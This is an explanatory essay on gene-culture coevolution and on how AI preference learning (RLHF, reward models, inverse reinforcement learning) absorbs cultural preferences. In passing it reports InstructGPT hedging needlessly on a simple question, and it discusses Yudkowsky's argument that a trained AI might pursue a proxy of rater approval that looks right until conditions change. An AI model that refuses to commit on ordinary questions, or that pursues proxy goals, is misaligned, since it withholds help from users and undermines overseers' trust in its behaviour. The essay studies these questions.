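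Culture can therefore change much faster than human genes but often does not. The two preferences that Feldman described, for small families and for sons, changed at very different speeds even within one population.

### Preferences that reduce the number of children

If a preference spreads within a few generations, genes have no time to change in response, even if the preference leaves people with fewer children. Henrich and McElreath noted that selection can favour wholesale copying despite the harmful habits it spreads. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson explain why selection could not simply make people choose better. A young Aleut hunter has to learn about kayaks, lamps, clothing and snow houses in the same way, so genes cannot specify in advance which designs are good.

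People find it particularly hard to judge whom to marry or how to divide their lives between work and family, because they cannot try many alternatives and the results take decades to appear. Boyd and Richerson conclude that more sceptical people would avoid some harmful beliefs but also lose useful knowledge.

The model of content bias shows how attractive a costly preference has to be. Suppose a share *p* of adults hold a preference that leaves them with a share *s* fewer children than other people, and children first learn what their parents prefer. The share of children who start out with the preference is

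*p*₁ = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sp*),

which is close to *p*(1 − *s*) while the preference is rare. The children then learn from each other, with a content bias of strength *B* in the preference's favour. This gives *p*′ = *p*₁ + *Bp*₁(1 − *p*₁), or approximately *p*₁(1 + *B*) while *p*₁ is small. Combining the two steps,

*p*′ ≈ (1 − *s*)(1 + *B*)*p*.

A rare preference therefore spreads if (1 − *s*)(1 + *B*) is greater than 1, or equivalently, if *B* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). If its holders have 20% fewer children, *B* must exceed 0.25 for the preference to spread.

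This assumes that children compare other people's preferences only once. If they do so *k* times while growing up, the condition becomes (1 − *s*)(1 + *B*)^*k* > 1, and a much weaker bias is enough.

| Reduction in children | *B* needed with one comparison | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 1.50 (impossible) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

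The entry of 1.50 is impossible because *B* cannot exceed 1. At that value, learners always choose the more attractive of two preferences. No value of *B* would be large enough for Dawkins's celibate priests, because they have no children to teach.

A preference that puts its holders at a disadvantage can survive more easily than it can spread. With *s* = 0.2 and one comparison, a preference that nearly everybody holds will last if *B* is above 0.20. With *B* = 0.22, it takes over if more than 60% of people hold it and dies out if fewer do. A custom that a church or state once imposed could therefore continue after enforcement ends, even though it would never have spread from a handful of people.

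### Why birth rates fell

Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. If a change in preferences caused a fall of this size, *s* would be about 0.6. Such a preference could not have spread if people learned it only from their parents, but a fairly weak bias would have been enough to spread it if young people kept comparing themselves with others.

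Boyd and Richerson explain small families by people's tendency to copy those with prestige. Long education and demanding jobs bring prestige but leave less time for children, so the people whom others most want to copy tend to have small families. Those who copy the ambitions of teachers and managers will usually end up with a small family too, even if they don't find one attractive in itself. Heidi Colleran and colleagues found that women in rural Poland had fewer children if their neighbours were better educated, even after accounting for the women's own education. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that birth rates fell in parts of Brazil once people there could watch soap operas in which most of the women had one child or none. This is good evidence of social learning, but viewers may have been drawn to the characters' way of life without thinking the characters prestigious.

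Lesley Newson and colleagues place more emphasis on the influence of relatives. A woman's mother and aunts share her genes, so they have an evolutionary reason to encourage her to have children, while her friends and coworkers do not. As people move to towns and spend less time with relatives, they hear less encouragement, and later give less to their own children. Birth rates should then keep falling for several generations after the move. In a role-playing experiment, women gave advice more favourable to having children when they played a mother than when they played a friend. This is weak support for the theory, since the women may have been acting out what they thought a mother would say.

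Economists can explain the decline in family size without any change in preferences. Gary Becker argued that the time spent raising children becomes more expensive as women's wages rise, and that parents have fewer children and spend more on each when schooling pays well. The same couple might choose five children on a farm and two in a city. When Mary Shenk and colleagues compared rival explanations using data from rural Bangladesh, economic factors predicted family size better than measures of cultural transmission did. This may be partly because a woman's schooling is easier to measure than the influence other people have on her. Schooling also changes whom she meets, so it is not a purely economic factor.

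Europe's fertility decline is harder to explain by economics alone. The European Fertility Project at Princeton found that the decline began at very different levels of development, and that provinces that shared a language or culture tended to change at about the same time. The American-born daughters of immigrants studied by Fernández and Fogli lived in the same economy, but their family sizes varied with their parents' country of origin.

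Some evolutionary ecologists suggest that where success depends on education, parents who concentrate on a few children might have more descendants in the long run. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this with Swedish records covering several generations. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but their parents had fewer descendants. Other evolutionary ecologists think small families result from an evolved desire for status, which once led to more surviving children but no longer does. This view is compatible with the prestige explanation, which also explains how people learn what confers status.

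Economic change probably explains much of the decline, while social learning helps explain why it was so fast and followed cultural boundaries. Genes could eventually push birth rates up again, because people who want more children tend to have more. But if genes account for a fifth of the variation in how many children people want, and parents, counted once for each child, want 0.3 more children than the average person, the next generation would want only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 more. At that rate, it would take fifty generations to reverse a fall of three children.

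### Whether genes hold culture on a leash

Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson thought that culture could not, in the long run, undermine the genetic traits that make it possible. *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) quotes their conclusion that natural selection operates "to keep culture on a leash". People learn culture with brains that genes help to build. If some people's genes make them likely to adopt ruinous preferences, those people will leave fewer descendants and the genes will become rarer.

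The strongest evidence for a genetic leash on culture comes from the distant past. Stone tools hardly changed for nearly two million years, probably because early humans lacked the mental capacity to develop them further. Genes also seem to affect the order in which languages acquire colour terms, typically black and white first, then red, then yellow or green, but they do not seem to limit how many terms a language ends up with. Waring and Wood also suggest that early humans may have been unable to pronounce *f* and *v* because of their bite. This is a doubtful example of a genetic limit, since people's bite may depend on how tough their food was in childhood.

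Boyd and Richerson reply that genes and culture influence each other. Their models set no fixed genetic limit on culture and allow useful culture to favour genes for learning even more. They accept that genes influence what people learn. Without inborn reactions such as the dislike of bitter tastes, they write, cultural evolution would lose its connection with genetic evolution and stop being useful. But these reactions are only rough guides, and people can learn to enjoy bitter drinks such as gin and tonic.

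Selection can favour people who copy others readily even if they sometimes copy ruinous preferences. Suppose that useful techniques give ready copiers 30% more children than people who copy nobody, and that harmful fashions then reduce that total by 10%. Ready copiers still have 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 times as many children. A gene that blocked only the harmful fashions would do better still, but its carriers would have to distinguish those fashions from useful techniques in advance.

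Waring and Wood find more evidence for culture's influence on genes than for genetic limits on culture. Models suggest that human brains tripled in size because larger brains could store more of what other people knew, and comparisons between species support this. Longer lives and menopause may have evolved because older people had valuable knowledge to pass on. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, because each change could have had several causes.

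Lumsden and Wilson are probably right that genes limit what culture can do to people over thousands of generations. A preference for having no children could not last if everybody held it. But we can predict little from this about what people will want in the next few centuries, because a population can survive with many different preferences.

### Whether culture has taken over

Waring and Wood go further than Boyd and Richerson and argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as humans' main system of inheritance. Culture usually solves a problem first, so genes have less opportunity to solve it. Waring and Wood call this cultural pre-emption. Cheese may be an example, because people who can make it have less need of a gene for digesting lactose. Medicine can also weaken selection. Caesarean sections save women who would once have died in childbirth, so a daughter born by Caesarean is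 slightly more likely to need one herself.

Waring and Wood add that the most important cultural solutions, such as hospitals, armies and schools, belong to groups. If groups increasingly determine who survives, selection may come to act on cultural groups more than on individuals. They compare this with the evolution of multicellular organisms, in which cells that once lived independently became parts of one body.

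In 2025 they restated the argument in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution* reports that they consider the argument testable and propose a way to measure the speed of the change. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast," Wood said in a statement quoted by Discover.

The measurements of speed don't support such a large claim. In their 2021 review, Waring and Wood cite two studies for the view that culture changes faster even on comparable scales. One is Perreault's, but the other, by Lambert and colleagues, found that modern culture and many animal populations change at about the same pace. Culture may still be much faster than human genetic evolution, because humans reproduce slowly. But speed alone doesn't show how much of human adaptation depends on culture and how much on genes.

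In ScienceAlert, Waring asks whether a person's genes or country matters more for how their life turns out. Country may well matter more for income or life expectancy. But, as with heritability, the answer depends on which people we compare, and country explains none of the differences between two Danes. A country's wealth depends on its resources and neighbours as well as the culture its people have inherited.

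Biologists have objected that human groups are too loosely organised for such a transition. Stephen Stearns argued that migration keeps groups genetically similar, and Eörs Szathmáry argued that groups do not last long enough. Waring and Wood make the good reply that groups can compete through their institutions even if their members are genetically alike. Selin Kesebir's objection is harder to answer because it also applies to culture. People belong to several groups at once and move between them, whereas a cell stays in one body. Waring and Wood answer that membership need not be exclusive as long as groups survive and reproduce. But it is not obvious what it means for a nation, a company or a religion to reproduce when the same people belong to all three.

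*The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* points out that ants and termites also farm and live in highly integrated societies, and asks whether it is enough to treat human farming as a variant of culture. If insects can reach a similar result without anything like human culture, the economics of growing food may explain some of what Waring and Wood attribute to cultural inheritance.

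Medicine may also change selection without weakening it overall. When most children survive, selection depends less on differences in survival and more on differences in how many children people have. The rise in the heritability of fertility in the United States would also have given selection more to act on.

Culture may now solve most human problems without determining most of what people want. Hospitals depend on centuries of accumulated knowledge, but people go to them because they are in pain or afraid of dying, and they would probably want relief from both in any culture.

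## What an AI picks up when it learns human preferences

Preference learning means training an AI on human choices or judgements so that it favours what people favour. Developers either ask people to compare the AI's outputs or infer what people want from their behaviour. Like a list of what hospital patients ask for, these records do not show which preferences people would have in any culture and which depend on their upbringing.

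### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge how well something is done even if they could not do it themselves. Most people can tell which of two backflips by a simulated robot is better, though hardly anyone could control each of its joints well enough to make it do one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AIs on such judgements. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

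In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model (an AI that learns to write by predicting how existing text continues). Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors also ranked the model's responses to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, one for each pair. From these comparisons the researchers built a reward model, which gives every response a score. They then had the language model write new responses and adjusted it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

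Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the Bradley–Terry model the prevalent approach, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still treats it as standard. The model gives each response a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict which response a person will choose. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training gradually adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If a share *p* of people choose response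 *a* over response *b*, the best-fitting gap between *a*'s score and *b*'s is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 88 choices out of 100 give a gap of about 2.

According to the formula, people almost never choose a much worse clip, but people sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one choice in ten is random, so the better clip has at most a 95% chance of being chosen, however large the gap between the two.

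In the last stage of training, the language model may produce responses quite different from the ones people compared, and the reward model, which learned from those comparisons, may give some of them undeservedly high scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty of β ln(π/π₀) from each score, where π is the response's current probability and π₀ is its probability before this stage. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

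Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Other contractors, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred it about as often. This is good evidence that the method produces answers contractors prefer, though both groups were hired through the same two companies.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which specifies how desirable each outcome is, and the AI learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI infers a reward function that would explain somebody's behaviour.

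Suppose a woman often walks past one bakery to reach another ten minutes further on. The algorithm begins with a guess about how much she values each shop's bread and how much she dislikes walking. It calculates how often someone with those values would visit each shop. If she visits the distant shop more often than predicted, the algorithm raises its estimate of how much she values that shop's bread and repeats the calculation until its predictions match her behaviour. It usually assumes people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the formula that reward models use.

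Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot reveal what a person wants without an assumption about how the person's wants lead to actions. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's mistakes and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose a woman walks to a distant shop for bread. She might love the shop's bread and plan well, hate it and always do the opposite of what would satisfy her, or want nothing at all and simply walk that way. Watching her for longer does not help, because each explanation fits everything she does. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because the second is about as simple as the first, and the third is simpler.

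In practice, people constantly guess what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe, and that an AI would need similar assumptions. Some of these are probably cultural. When the descendants of German Catholics in Illinois turned down a good price for a farm, a neighbour who saw farming as a business might have thought they were making a mistake. An AI with the neighbour's assumptions would infer the wrong preference from accurate data.

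Behaviour also leaves it unclear whether somebody wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a woman called Miriam who gets vaccinated against flu. If having flu is worth −100 to her and the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccination is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her, but only because it makes flu less likely. An algorithm that treated vaccination as rewarding in itself would predict that she would still want it in a place without flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes that AIs should represent how one value depends on another, which would also let them predict preferences that people have not had a chance to show. Most people have never had to avoid a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can infer that they would want to, since they value their health. The proposal seems sensible for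 means, but it is less helpful for ends, because two people with equally accurate beliefs can still want different things.

### Why the causes of a preference stay hidden

Suppose three people each choose rice over a bitter vegetable dish 88% of the time. One was born unusually sensitive to bitterness, another follows a taboo, and the third ate the same vegetables for lunch. The fitted gap between the dishes is 2 for each person. If the taboo disappeared and all three came back a week later, the first would still choose rice 88% of the time, while the other two might choose it only half the time. This difference can't be predicted from the original choices.

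A reward model or an inferred reward function therefore records preferences that genes, culture and circumstances produced together. These causes need not add up as neatly as they do here, because genes and cuisine can interact, as they do in a love of chilli. Researchers can learn more about the causes if they record where each person grew up and question the same people again in different circumstances. To separate genes from upbringing, they would need to study twins, adoptees or migrants, as they do in research on attitudes to risk. The data behind InstructGPT could not support such an analysis. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so in most cases the researchers could not tell whether the others would have agreed.

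The instructions given to raters also shape the preferences an AI learns. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its response was that there were too many unknown factors to predict the result accurately. The training treated ratings that followed an instruction as a preference for hedging.

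### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 70% of raters come from a group that prefers answer *x* to answer *y* 90% of the time, and 30% come from a group that prefers *x* only 20% of the time. If the developer pools their comparisons, the rate at which raters prefer *x* is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69.

The fitted reward gap is ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8 in favour of *x*. Fitting each group separately would give a gap of 2.2 for the larger group and −1.4 for the smaller one, so the pooled gap doesn't match either group's preferences.

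Training against this score magnifies the majority's preference. If the language model gave *x* and *y* equally often at first and β is 0.1, the best balance of score and penalty makes *x* about 3,000 times as likely as *y*. Almost everyone gets *x*, including the people who usually prefer *y*. This resembles an extreme form of conformist bias, because the AI turns a 69% preference into nearly 100% of its answers. If it gave each group that group's favourite, its answers would match people's preferences 87% of the time rather than 69%.

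In this example, *x* wins if the group that likes it supplies more than 43% of the raters. It can win even when that group is a minority, because the group's members agree with each other more than the other group's members do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with enough data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model's scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins.

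The rule can give surprising results when there are more than two answers. Suppose 60% of raters rank *x* first, *y* second and *z* third, while 40% rank *y* first, *z* second and *x* third.

| Answer | Wins against *x* | Wins against *y* | Wins against *z* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| *y* | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| *z* | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The highest score goes to *y*, although 60% of raters prefer *x* to *y*. If the developer had never shown anyone *z*, *x* would have won. What an AI learns about people's preferences therefore depends partly on which alternatives people saw. The 60% could also make *x* win if they all falsely claimed to prefer *z* to *y*, which would lower the average for *y* to 40%.

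Comparisons can also hide how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students in the United States on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Say that the other content is worth 1 point to each of the 80% of users with high incomes, and that information about the grant is worth 10 points to each of the remaining 20%. On average, the grant information is worth 2 points per user and the other content is worth 0.8. But if each user chooses what is worth more to them, the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the chatbot learns to leave out the grant.

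Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict without labels showing which raters had used which criterion. A developer can take a wide range of scores as a sign that hidden context is affecting the judgements, but cannot tell from it who disagrees or why.

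Disagreement among the people who rate an AI's responses can come from mistakes or from different preferences, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which. Ouyang and colleagues' roughly 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That would happen if they all had the same preferences but each mistakenly chose the worse response 16% of the time. It would also happen if 84% always preferred one response and 16% always preferred the other. In the second case, training would have treated the minority's consistent preferences as errors.

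### Agents trained on Latino and White Americans

One way to avoid pooling is to train a separate AI on each group. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (PLOS ONE, 2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues did this with 110 Latino and 190 White adults in the United States. Participants played a cooking game in which they had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they could. A computer-controlled player had to walk much further to fetch onions and kept calling for help. Participants could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left them less time for their own soup.

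In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, so group membership accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in sharing. In the second round, participants played in the less convenient kitchen, and a random half received onions from the other player. When they returned to the better kitchen, those who had received help shared considerably more than before, and the others did not. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round.

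The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 2,958 short recordings from the first round. In each recording, a participant picked up an onion and took it either to the bridge or to their own pot. If having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward function learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants. The researchers then redesigned the kitchen in six ways, some of which made sharing harder. In every layout, the agent trained on Latino participants valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the agent trained on White participants.

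Oliveira and colleagues also tried the learned rewards in a different task. At each of 100 steps, an agent could either keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The agent with rewards learned from Latino participants gave more often. But the researchers had matched "the other player has an onion" to "the other agent has money" by hand, and had carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. An agent rewarded more when the other agent has money can be expected to give more. The result shows that learned rewards can work in a new task once somebody has done the difficult part of matching up the two situations.

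No human participants did the money task, so we don't know whether Latino and White Americans would differ in the same way there. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study that gives reason to doubt it, in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People's preferences in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to their preferences in another, even within one culture.

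It is also uncertain how much of the original difference was cultural. Women made up 78% of the White participants but 52% of the Latino ones, and the researchers mention gender and political leaning as other influences on sharing. Participants received the same pay however many soups they made, so generosity cost them no money. The algorithm would have learned the same two reward functions whatever caused the difference in behaviour.

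### Whose values language models reflect

Language models learn first from text and then from raters' comparisons of their responses. Neither source represents humanity evenly. Over 96% of the data that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT, for example, was in English. *Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, compared GPT models' responses to psychological tests with those of people around the world. The models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and the resemblance declined with cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of −0.70). This is strong evidence of a skew in those models, but it does not show how much came from the text and how much from the raters.

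A model's answers also depend on how people ask. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o to answer 72 survey questions, each with two possible answers, as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They had it pick an option, reason before picking, or express an opinion in a situation such as a radio interview or a blog post. The table shows how closely its answers matched those of real people from each country. Higher scores mean a closer match.

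| Country | Picks an option | Reasons, then picks | Responds in a situation | Unclassifiable responses in situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Asking the model to reason first raised the score by 0.05 to 0.08, about as much as the difference between the United States and India. The confidence intervals for the different formats overlap, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the order of the formats is the same in all four countries. The scores for responses in situations are less reliable because they leave out the large share of responses that took no clear side, which may have come mostly from the questions people disagree on most.

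Bravansky and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o imitates people from a given country, not which values it expresses when nobody mentions a country. A model could imitate Indian respondents well and still give American answers by default. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest models. Still, if the format of a question can matter as much as the country, no single survey can establish which culture's values a model has. A developer who corrected a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might still find the same skew in its blog posts.

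### Whether training resembles evolution or growing up

AI researchers also disagree about whether training is more like genetic evolution or a person's learning within a culture. The two comparisons lead to different expectations about the values an AI will acquire.

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but hardly anyone's main aim is to spread their genes. People want things that used to go along with doing so, such as sweet food and sex. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for pleasing raters might come to pursue something that accompanied the raters' approval during training, and its behaviour would look right until conditions changed.

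Social learning probably helped spread the modern preference for small families, so although that preference seems to support Yudkowsky, it does not show what selection on genes produces by itself.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, thinks we can learn very little about AI training from evolution. Selection acted on people's values only indirectly, through genes. Genes build a brain that finds certain things rewarding and learns in certain ways, and the brain then acquires values from experience. AI training changes the network itself, much as learning changes a brain. Steven Byrnes had already made a similar argument in more detail. Pope adds that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have valued it and selection could not favour people who did. This obstacle is smaller for a language model, because it is trained on many discussions of honesty and kindness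 before anyone rewards it for either.

If Pope is right, an AI's values should have a lot in common with what its training rewarded, just as someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to want a world without them, however powerful they became. Pope does not claim the match would be perfect. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member, because they have come to care about their family and not just about reward. The comparison with people also suggests that an AI would pick up its raters' local customs along with their more widely shared values, as a child does.

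An obvious objection is that children are born with a dislike of bitter tastes and an interest in other people, and they seem to be selective about whom they copy. A cat that grows up in the same house as a child acquires few of the family's values. An AI lacks a child's inborn reactions, so similar experiences might give it quite different values. Byrnes agrees with Pope that learning is the better comparison, but has emphasised how much human kindness depends on inborn social drives.

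Some values are also too unsettled to teach an AI reliably through rewards. Many people want to do what is right, but even philosophers disagree about what that involves. If raters reward an AI for behaviour they consider right, it may learn their culture's idea of what is right.

Pope estimated that about 60% of our expectations about AI values should be based on human learning, 4% on evolution, and the rest on other sources. He later gave much more weight to experiments on AI systems, which seems wise, because the existing examples often fit the comparisons with both human learning and evolution. For example, InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin could be a habit it picked up from its raters, or a by-product of their approval that persisted after it stopped being useful.

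A better test would resemble the experiment where rats kept working for a signal after they stopped wanting the sugar that used to follow it. Developers could reward two things that always occur together in training, then separate them and see which one the AI pursues. If people who knew the training data could usually predict the result, that would support Pope's comparison. If the results kept surprising them, Yudkowsky's would look stronger.

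## Whose preferences an AI should learn

Even if developers could predict exactly which values an AI would acquire from training, they would still have to decide which values it should acquire. They cannot settle that question with dual inheritance theory and memetics alone. Suppose researchers proved that a village keeps its food taboo only because each generation copied the majority. To conclude that an AI should ignore the taboo, we would also need a moral premise, such as that a preference doesn't count if its holder never examined it. Someone who thinks people's wishes deserve respect regardless of their origin could accept the same history and conclude that the AI should help the villagers keep the taboo.

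The naturalistic fallacy is the mistake of deriving a value from facts alone. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* argues that avoiding it still leaves room for research on where values come from. That seems right, because moral premises often refer to facts. If we decide that an AI should disregard wishes people hold only out of fear, we need psychologists to find out which wishes those are.

### Each person's present preferences

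The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks an AI should serve the preferences people already have. Sarma and Hay (2016) summarise his three principles in *Mammalian Value Systems*: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from people's choices.

Uncertainty about what people want gives such a machine a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a household robot estimates a 60% chance that its owner would like her garden replanted, worth 10 to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and she refuses whenever she would hate the result, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

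This answer is attractive because nobody has to judge anybody else's upbringing. A woman who loves chilli because her family cooked with it enjoys her dinner as much as she would if the taste were inborn. Russell also wants the machine to predict what each person wants rather than adopt one set of values for everyone, so it could cook beef for one household and lentils for another.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, object that humanity includes sadists, and that its moral record gives little reason to think that following human preferences would prevent a catastrophe. One reply, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is to give no weight to any desire for others to suffer. This excludes sadistic preferences, but it requires judging preferences by their content, so the AI would no longer serve whatever preferences people have.

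People's choices also differ from what they say they believe. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. Therefore, many parents probably hit their children without thinking it necessary. An AI that watched these parents would reach a different conclusion about what they want than an AI that asked them.

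### Preferences adapted to hardship

Some people want little because they have learned to expect little. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Philosophers and economists use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form in response to having few options.

The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a 1944 survey near Calcutta, conducted the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had become used to deprivation. If he was right, an AI that allocated medical care according to people's complaints would have given most of it to the men, even though the widows were no healthier. But the survey cannot show whether the widows had stopped wanting better health or had learned not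 to complain.

This difference matters because people who accept a bad arrangement often still want a better one. A wife who obeys her husband because she has no income may prefer obedience to destitution but not to independence. An AI could ask what she would choose if she had her own money, or help her get some and see whether her choices change. If she still preferred the arrangement, we would have less reason to call her preference adaptive, though habits can outlast the conditions that produced them.

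Kazeev and Phan argue that people also adapt their values to corrupt institutions. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten respondents to the World Values Survey said that getting a job through *wasta*, or personal connections, was common. Kazeev and Phan consider this a rational response to institutions that serve the elite, and warn that an AI that helped people use connections would strengthen those institutions. But respondents who said the practice was common didn't necessarily want it. Someone who asks a cousin for a job may wish they lived in a country where that was unnecessary. In that case, the AI would be mistaking a means for an end.

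### A core that evolution gave everyone

Sarma and Hay suggest looking beneath present preferences for something more widely shared. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian values, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems that mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

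This approach might reveal agreement beneath apparent conflicts. In Sarma and Hay's example, one friend wants Indian food for the spice and the other wants Italian for the noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both. Sarma and Hay suggest that some conflicts between cultures may similarly be between "positions" rather than the values beneath them, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find solutions people have missed.

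A shared core would also help an AI interpret behaviour, which it cannot do without prior assumptions. Sarma and Hay imagine a robot that cooks the family pet because meat is nutritious. Suppose everything the robot has seen is twice as likely if the animal is a pet as if it is livestock. A robot that started at 50% would then put the chance that the animal is a pet at 67%, while one that started 95% confident that families are attached to animals in the house would put it at 97%.

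In a more ambitious version of this answer, human values would be whatever evolution has led nearly all people to prefer, and AIs would complete the research in evolutionary psychology needed to identify those preferences. This definition would give only a partial ordering of outcomes. It would rank the survival of humanity above its extinction, for example, but might not rank a society with more personal freedom against one with stronger families.

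One problem is that people share bad impulses as well as good ones. Rage is on Panksepp and Biven's list, and people probably also evolved a tendency to favour their own group. Concern for all human beings may owe much more to culture. A defender could reply that humans also evolved the capacity to reflect on their impulses and overrule them. But then reflection, rather than the shared core, determines which impulses the AI should follow.

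Sarma and Hay propose mammalian values as a first guess at human values, which an AI would refine by observing people. That makes the proposal more plausible, but it also means that mammalian values help an AI learn what people want without settling whose wants should prevail.

The boundaries between the three parts are also uncertain, since genes and cuisine together produce a love of chilli. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) uses a different division, with a separate category for human elaborations of mammalian drives, such as storytelling and gift giving. It also warns that many findings in psychology and biology may not replicate, and proposes repeating the important studies as the next step.

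### Whether a value's origin can discredit it

Some philosophers argue instead that our evolutionary history gives us reason to distrust our values. Dale and Saad explain the reasoning with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

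The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection shaped a value and that selection does not track moral truth. The conclusion is that we have no justification for the value, though the value may still be right.

The philosopher Sharon Street applies this to all values. She argues that anyone who believes in moral truths independent of our attitudes faces a dilemma. They could say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped those truths, which Street considers scientifically unacceptable. But if selection had no connection with those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be correct. Street avoids the dilemma by holding that moral truth depends on our attitudes.

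Other debunking arguments are narrower. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoism but not concern for everyone's good, and François Jaquet argues that they undermine our bias in favour of our own species.

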